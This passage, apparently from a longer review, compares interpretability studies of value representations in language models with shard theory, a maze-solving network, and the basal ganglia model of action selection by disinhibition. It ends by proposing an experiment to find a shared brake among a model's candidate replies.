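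Kang and colleagues inferred a causal graph from the answers, showing which values influence which others. It predicted the side effects of steering better than a graph that GPT-4o had drawn from Schwartz's theory. In Llama, steering a feature changed 74% of the values that the inferred graph predicted would change, and 46% of the rest. In Gemma, the figures were 57% and 51%. But the arrows in these graphs connect questionnaire scores, so they don't identify a path inside the network by which one value acts on another. A single feature that feeds into several values could produce all the arrows.

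### Two values in one request

Little published work examines the internals of a language model while two values conflict. The closest is *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026). Che and Wu wrote requests that put two of ten values in conflict. For example, asking how to knock down a wasp nest without professional help sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values.

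For each pair of values, Che and Wu fitted a direction in the activations that predicts the difference between the two scores. They then tested whether all these directions could come from one shared structure. In the simplest version, the model's activations supply a single number $z$, each value has a fixed loading $\lambda$, and the predicted lead of value $i$ over value $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z$$

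If harmlessness has a loading of 0.4 and helpfulness a loading of −0.3, the predicted lead is 1.4 for harmlessness at $z = 2$ and 0.7 for helpfulness at $z = -1$.

Across five models, this formula predicted the outcomes for pairs that Che and Wu had left out of the fitting, with average scores of 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they also used some labels from the target pair, they predicted outcomes from activations before the reply began with scores of 0.79 to 0.88 in three Qwen models, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier given only the text. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along directions built from other pairs shifted the trade-off the intended way on all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

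The formula resembles bidding, but the same $z$ sets the strength of every value. Shard theory needs each shard to have its own activity, as in the weighted sum, so that the toy-shard can stay strong while the juice-shard fades. Adding a constant to all the loadings also leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot tell from the formula whether harmlessness became stronger or helpfulness became weaker.

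A single scale from doing what the user wants to protecting someone would explain most of these results without separate values. It would also explain why the formula worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy and less well for conflicts between protective values such as fairness and privacy. Steering with a direction from a different pair still moved the trade-off by more than 10 points in 86% of comparisons, and adding a second dimension barely improved the predictions. Removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal intact, so the scale is not just refusal. Che and Wu leave it to future causal tests to determine how the model itself resolves such conflicts.

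Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for individual attention heads instead. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones, and called the heads with the most accurate classifiers "value heads". In Llama 3.1 8B, almost completely suppressing the top 15% of honesty heads cut the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while doing the same to random heads cut it to 41%. The difference was smaller for harmlessness heads. On one set of harmful requests, suppressing them cut the share of harmless replies from 48% to 22%, compared with 28% for random heads.

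If harmlessness heads suppress helpfulness, switching them off should make the model more helpful. Ma and colleagues found that switching off the heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty affected the other two values, but the three groups share many heads, so the experiment can't isolate an effect of one value on another. In the heads shared by honesty and harmlessness, the directions for the two values were mostly close to perpendicular, and only a few were between 90 and 120 degrees apart. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness, which people often describe as competing, were somewhat similar. Even a wide angle would be evidence only that a head's output represents two values as opposed, not that one suppresses the other.

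### The mouse and the cheese

The most direct test of shard theory so far used a network that doesn't process language. Langosco and colleagues had trained a vision network with 3.5 million parameters to steer a mouse through mazes. The network was rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

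In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps. It was also more likely to go for cheese near the top-right corner, where it had found cheese in training. We would expect this under shard theory if a cheese-shard is most active in situations like those that earned rewards.

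Halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. By inspection, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with their activity in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also some other information.

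Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value could send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the path to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

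They also built a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Alex Turner built a similar vector for the corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did almost nothing. Turner could not explain why adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector failed.

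### What the maze leaves out

This network is easier to test than a language model. It learned from rewards alone, so imitation of human text can't explain its goals. Its goals are also places, so a researcher can see which one the mouse is pursuing and move the target without changing the image. The network comes closer than any of the language-model experiments to passing the tests for context-dependent strength, goals and formation by reward, but it provides much less evidence on whether one goal inhibits another.

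When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, they got both effects, and were surprised that the two did not "destructively interfere". Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. Two goals that oppose each other without suppressing each other would produce this result, although an additive output does not exclude mutual suppression. This is also a weak test of conflict, because both changes favour the corner. Strengthening both goals at once would be more informative, but adding the cheese vector has no effect even on its own.

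The researchers found circuits only for the cheese, so they could not measure whether cheese-seeking suppresses a corner circuit. The 11 cheese channels are all in one layer of a network without memory, so they can't inhibit each other within a forward pass. In an earlier blog post of the same name, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) left for later work the question of how the circuits combine to produce a decision. They also asked whether "conflict" between a cheese shard and a corner shard was a reasonable description, and answered "Not quite". In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

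A commenter on the post questioned whether the cheese channels are related to motivation, since they could simply encode where the mouse "believes" the cheese is. The failure of the added cheese vector fits this objection, because a network that already detects the cheese may gain nothing from a stronger signal. One reply was that a motivation is just a set of computations that attract the mouse to a target, so a channel that supplies the target is part of it. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the channel an input to those computations. Another part of the network could determine how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese, and that is where one would look for competition.

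Turner later tried the cheese vector on networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed in smaller or larger areas. Subtracting the vector worked in every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the effect was less clear in one of them. The only network that never went out of its way for it had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right square. That network received the same reward for the same cheese but learned only to go to the corner. This supports the claim that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it without itself becoming the goal, but one would also expect the same result from any learner that had no need to look for the cheese.

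### Looking for shards in weight changes

In the maze, the researchers knew which two goals to look for. A more recent proposal is to search for shards without specifying them in advance. It starts from Pope and Turner's idea that each shard results from similar past rewards. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in many small updates, and two updates could count as similar if they change the weights in similar ways.

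The proposal is to train a sparse autoencoder on these updates instead of on activations. Each direction in its dictionary would be a shard. One update could contribute to several shards. For example, a single reward might strengthen both crying and reaching for a lollipop.

The main difficulty is size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a single update is a list of 7 billion numbers, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing 10,000 updates would take 140 terabytes, and a dictionary of 10,000 directions would need 70 trillion parameters. Researchers could study only some of the weights, train the autoencoder during reinforcement learning so they need to keep only recent updates, or use compressed (low-rank) versions of the directions.

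Updates may also be impossible to rewrite as sums of only a few directions. One reason to hope they can be is that Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes language models' weights very sparsely. Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens or weakens a few existing circuits, as shard theory would also predict.

No experiment has yet tested the proposal. If it worked, it would identify how rewards had changed the model, but not whether the change was a value. Rewards for correct answers in mathematics might produce a direction for checking arithmetic, which is a skill. To tell skills from values, researchers would still have to remove each direction from the weights and see whether the model began to favour different outcomes or only became worse at reaching the same ones.

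## The basal ganglia model of selection by disinhibition

The studies of the maze-solving network did not establish how its pursuits of the cheese and the corner combine into one decision. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty faces a similar problem, because it can't go after food and water at the same time. Many neuroscientists think vertebrates solve it with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In the best-known account, the basal ganglia inhibit every action by default and select one by lifting its inhibition.

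Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, treated this as a case of the general "selection problem", which arises whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at once. They described competitors as "bidding" for the use of muscles, the word Pope and Turner later used for shards. They compared three designs. In a layered design from robotics, each layer can inhibit the layers below it but not those above, so the designer has to fix the priorities in advance. In a fully connected network, every competitor inhibits every other, and a small lead grows until one wins. With a central selector, each competitor has one connection to the selector and one back from it.

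Ten competitors need 90 connections in the fully connected network but only 20 with a central selector. Redgrave and colleagues argued that evolution should favour the design with fewer connections for systems spread widely through the brain. They did not claim that the basal ganglia make every selection, and they expected some mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia.

### One brake for all actions

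The neurons in the output nuclei of the basal ganglia are inhibitory and fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, so they continually inhibit the regions that produce movement. In a 1990 review, Chevalier and Deniau described how the striatum, the large input structure, could trigger a movement by silencing some of these neurons. This process is called disinhibition because the striatum inhibits neurons that are themselves inhibitory.

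Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the idea into a mathematical model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Each action has a salience, which measures how strongly the animal's needs and surroundings favour it. A group of neurons in each nucleus, called a channel, represents the action. "Direct pathway" neurons from the striatum inhibit only their own action's output channel, while the subthalamic nucleus excites all the output channels. As Humphries and Gurney explain in their retrospective on the model, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021), the winner is the action whose focused inhibition most outweighs the broad excitation.

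In a simplified version, if $s_i$ is the salience of action $i$, the inhibition that holds it back is

$$h_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; 0.1 + 0.5\sum_j s_j - s_i\Bigr)$$

and the animal performs the action when $h_i$ is zero. The sum over all actions is the shared brake, and the subtracted $s_i$ is the direct pathway. The table follows an animal that can feed, drink or flee.

| Salience of feeding, drinking, fleeing | Inhibition on each | Result |
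|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | The animal feeds |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | It does none of them |
| 0.7, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0.9 | It drinks |

When drinking rises from 0.4 to 0.6, feeding stops, even though the two aren't directly connected. Drinking adds to the brake, which acts on everything. Feeding and drinking therefore suppress each other through a third component. With these numbers, an action needs a salience at least 0.2 above the combined salience of its rivals to be selected.

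That requirement would stop an animal with many options from acting. If five more actions with a salience of 0.1 joined the first row, the inhibition on feeding would rise from 0 to 0.25. The full model avoids this with a loop in which the subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus and the globus pallidus inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so the brake grows more slowly as competitors join. In the example, lowering the factor of 0.5 to 0.3 would release feeding again but leave an inhibition of 0.21 on drinking.

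The animal could also switch back and forth between two competing actions if their salience were nearly equal. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that releasing an action sends positive feedback to the system that requested it. If this raised the salience of feeding from 0.7 to 0.9, the animal would keep feeding when the salience of drinking rose to 0.6.

In the 2001 model, dopamine strengthens the direct pathway and weakens the indirect pathway, a longer route through the globus pallidus that classic accounts associate with holding actions back. If a loss of dopamine weakened the direct pathway by a fifth, the inhibition on feeding in the first row would be 0.14, and the animal would not move. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, often have trouble starting movements. Gurney and colleagues later added learning to the model. Dopamine now also signals the difference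 between expected and actual reward, and this signal changes the connections from the cortex to the striatum.

### Evidence that release matters

If constant inhibition holds actions back, an animal without it should be unable to resist them. Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs removed this inhibition from a part of the rat midbrain that controls orienting. The rats turned toward anything that touched their whiskers, tried to bite it, and did not get used to repeated touches. Similar treatments made monkeys move their eyes compulsively.

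*Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013) reports a more specific test that used light to activate each pathway. Both pathways excited some output neurons and inhibited others, so the wiring is more complicated than in the model. But the direct pathway's ability to start movement depended on the output neurons it inhibited, and the indirect pathway's ability to stop movement depended most on those it excited.

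Engineers have also used the model to control robots. According to *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), it gave a small wheeled robot coherent sequences of behaviour under a wide range of conditions. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues gave a simulated animal two copies of the circuit. One selected a single act, such as taking in energy. The other had 36 channels for directions of travel and blended all the directions it released. Starting an act in the first circuit increased the inhibition in the second, so the animal stopped to take in energy. These projects show that the circuit can select actions, but not that brains use it that way.

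### Both pathways at once

Cui and colleagues found in 2013 that the direct and indirect pathways become active together, up to half a second before a movement. In the simplest version of the model, the direct pathway is active when an animal moves and the indirect pathway when it holds still. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, some researchers saw the finding as a challenge to the classic account, while others thought the indirect pathway might be inhibiting rival actions. The review favors a third explanation, in which both pathways respond to the same action, the direct pathway to the reasons for it and the indirect pathway to the reasons against it. Some joint activity is expected because single nerve endings from the cortex contact neurons of both pathways.

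The direct and indirect pathways can be active together and still have opposed effects. *Action suppression reveals opponent parallel control via striatal circuits* also found joint activity during movement, but argues for opposed control based on a task in which mice had to hold back an action for some time. In the choice task of *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, the direct pathway's effect on choice was proportional to its activity, while the indirect pathway's effect rose and then fell as its activity increased. Neither a simple go/no-go model nor one based on joint activity could reproduce these results.

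### Choosing, timing or vigour

A more serious objection is that the basal ganglia may not choose actions at all. *Basal ganglia contributions to motor control*, a review of experiments on their main output region for body movements, found consistent support for a role in learning and in vigour (how fast and forcefully an animal moves), but more problems with the idea that they select movements. A 2021 review, *Mechanisms of Network Interactions for Flexible Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Mediated Action Control*, likewise calls the basal ganglia's role in selecting actions "strongly contested".

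*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reports some of the strongest evidence against release by a pause. The activity of an output nucleus rose instead of falling while mice reached for water. A rise in total output is compatible with the model. In the worked example, the combined inhibition of the three actions is 0.3 when none has any salience and 0.9 in the first row, where the animal feeds. However, silencing the nucleus should have released movements, and it made the mice reach less often and more slowly. A 12.5-millisecond pause in its output could abort a reach in progress. Silencing may have disrupted the reach by releasing several incompatible movements at once, but even then, stimulating the nucleus should have held the mice back, and it made them faster. Another recent study found that stimulation impaired reaching,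 so the experimental results conflict as well as their interpretations.

The activity of individual output neurons fits the model better than their combined output does. *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements* found that a single neuron in the mouse could pause during one forelimb movement and fire more during another. The study also recorded from the brainstem neurons that receive these signals, and linked the changes to the release and suppression of movement. In this account, basal ganglia output still releases and suppresses movement, but it acts on small parts of a movement as well as on whole actions.

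In *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, Humphries doubts that on-off signals could carry enough information. The mouse's main output nucleus has about 12,000 neurons, and he estimates that the regions it controls have between 13 and 154 times as many. If each output neuron could only be on or off, it would carry one bit. Humphries, who also co-authored the favourable retrospective, proposes that each neuron's activity instead sets the strength of a pattern of inhibition across its targets, so increases in firing would matter as much as pauses.

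The shared brake is also disputed. Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2025), in *Beyond the Brake*, recorded 187 neurons in the subthalamic nucleus of two monkeys that were accepting or rejecting objects. About 89% of the neurons behaved as if they promoted action, for example by firing more for rewarding objects. But a brake would also become more active when the monkey saw something worth choosing, because in the model the subthalamic nucleus responds to the salience of every action, including the winner. Nearly half of the neurons fired more for good objects and less for bad ones, which is harder to explain if the brake adds up all the options.

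Other accounts place the choice in the cortex. *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on recordings from several brain regions, describes a competition in the motor areas of the cortex. In its account, the globus pallidus mainly signals urgency, and the competition becomes winner-take-all as urgency grows. *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (Arakawa, 2024) presents a program in which a simulated cortex proposes an action and simulated basal ganglia learn from reward whether to allow it. The program learned a simple task with two actions, so this arrangement can work too.

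Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, inhibited each pathway while mice weighed evidence. The two pathways pushed activity in the recorded cortical area in opposite directions along the axis that separated the two choices. The classic account predicts that they would raise and lower the area's overall activity, but they did not. This supports a role for the pathways in choosing, though not by simple disinhibition.

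Humphries and Gurney concede that the 2001 model was flawed from the start. For instance, it left out the internal wiring of the striatum and treated the globus pallidus as a single population of neurons. They defend the model as useful rather than correct. It is best treated the same way here, because it specifies separate parts that one can look for in a language model, whether or not the brain combines them as the model proposes.

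### Part by part

| Part of the model | Closest match in language models | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Constant inhibition by default | "Can't answer" features in Haiku, gate features in Gemma | Close, but each affects one kind of reply |
| Release by inhibiting the inhibitor | Known-answer features in Haiku, evidence carriers in Gemma | Close |
| Brake shared by all actions | The softmax, entropy neurons | Partial |
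| Feedback that sustains the winner | Text the model has already written | Indirect |
| Dopamine | Training on rewards or preferences | Learning only |

Default inhibition and its release are the parts of the basal ganglia model with the closest counterparts in language models, in Haiku's "can't answer" features and Gemma's gates. But a language model has to produce a token, so it can't suppress all output the way the output nuclei can hold an animal still. Haiku withholds an answer by promoting an apology, which is itself one of the competing replies.

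These examples fit the layered design from robotics at least as well as they fit a central selector, because the inhibition seems to run only one way. Training set the priority here, rather than a designer as in the robots.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that ordinary self-attention has no separate gate. Attention ranks information in the same operation that retrieves it, so no independent circuit can withhold or release information or respond to reward. This describes the architecture fairly, but training can produce gates that the architecture does not include. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer on a working-memory task. The model read a series of symbols, each with an instruction to store or ignore it, and had to judge whether a new symbol matched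 the one currently stored in one of two "registers".

The model that Traylor and colleagues analysed answered every test question correctly. Its second layer gave 86.8% of its attention to items marked "store" and 0.4% to items marked "ignore". When they changed "store" to "ignore" in only one item's key vectors, which determine how well the item matches later queries, attention moved away from that item every time. The keys thus act like a gate on what enters memory, and the queries like a gate on what leaves it. This parallels the role in memory that models give the basal ganglia, but the gate selects which item the model reads and does not hold back competing replies.

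### Is there a shared brake?

The softmax comes surprisingly close to one. Humphries and Gurney describe a version of the basal ganglia model by Rafal Bogacz in which each output represents the negative logarithm of an option's probability, given the evidence so far. If $y_i$ is the logarithm of how well option $i$ predicts that evidence, and all options were equally likely at the start, the output is

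$$-\log p_i = \log \sum_j e^{y_j} - y_i$$

Every option contributes to the sum, which suppresses all of them, and each option's own score counteracts that suppression. A language model's final softmax performs the same calculation on its logits. In Bogacz's version, the animal then waits until one output falls below a threshold. Scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 give probabilities of 41%, 37% and 22%, so a threshold equivalent to 90% would hold back all three options, whereas a language model would still sample a token. The final softmax also comes after the last layer, so it cannot lower the activity of any mechanism inside the network during that pass.

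*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a learned mechanism with a similar reach. "Entropy neurons" write large vectors in directions that barely affect any particular logit. This lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and brings the logits closer together. Removing the three strongest such neurons from GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without normalisation, removing them had almost no effect on the loss.

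Entropy neurons therefore act on all candidate tokens through one shared quantity. This rescaling can only make a choice less certain, not prevent it or change which token leads. A brake like the one in the basal ganglia model would also have to grow stronger as the competing options grew stronger.

The other two parts have weaker matches. Computation in a transformer runs only forward, so a winning mechanism cannot strengthen its own input within a pass. The nearest equivalent is the text the model has already written, which becomes input to later passes. Once Haiku had begun a sentence during an attack, it tended to finish it before refusing. A model that writes out its reasoning can also delay its answer, much as Bogacz's version waits for more evidence, but it does this by producing other tokens.

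Training on rewards resembles the role of dopamine in learning, and training on preferences helped create the default "No" in OLMo. But this training can change almost any weight, while dopamine in the basal ganglia model changes connections in one place. Reward no longer affects a language model once training ends, so nothing matches dopamine's immediate effect on how easily an action is selected. Sampling temperature, which divides every logit, also makes choices more or less variable, but a user sets it from outside the language model.

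### An experiment to find one

The robots in these studies mostly chose among behaviours that engineers had designed separately. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the channels. They could give the model an ambiguous request that it might answer, refuse or ask the user to clarify. For each of these responses, they would need a feature in an early layer that promotes it and one in a late layer that tracks its strength. A brake on the response would have to lie in the layers between those two features.

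The researchers would then strengthen the early feature for the clarifying question in small steps, on fixed text, and measure the late features for answering and refusing. Measuring features instead of probabilities prevents the final softmax from affecting the result, and holding the normalisation factors fixed rules out simple rescaling as an explanation. If there is a shared brake, both late features should fall, and the late feature for answering should also fall when the researchers strengthen the early feature for refusing instead. Some component between the early and late features should become more active whichever reply they strengthen.

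The decisive test is to reset that component to its original level while the clarifying question stays strong. In the worked example, drinking's rise from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the brake from 0.7 to 0.8. Returning the brake to 0.7 brings the inhibition on feeding back to 0 and on fleeing back to 0.6, even though drinking is still at 0.6. If the replies inhibited each other directly, resetting the component would change little, and the researchers would have to cut the paths between the replies to restore the weakened ones. If the component is a shared brake, turning it up alone should weaken all three replies, including any the researchers didn't use to find it. Resetting random components of similar size would be a control.

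The researchers should test separately for competition for attention by running the experiment once with attention free to change and once with it held fixed. If the late features fall only when attention can change, the competition probably happens through attention, and the next step would be to look for a component that controls it.

Haiku's "can't answer" features, which become less active when a question has a single well-known answer, would be a good place to start. If they also work as a shared brake, they should become more active when a question has two equally strong but incompatible answers.
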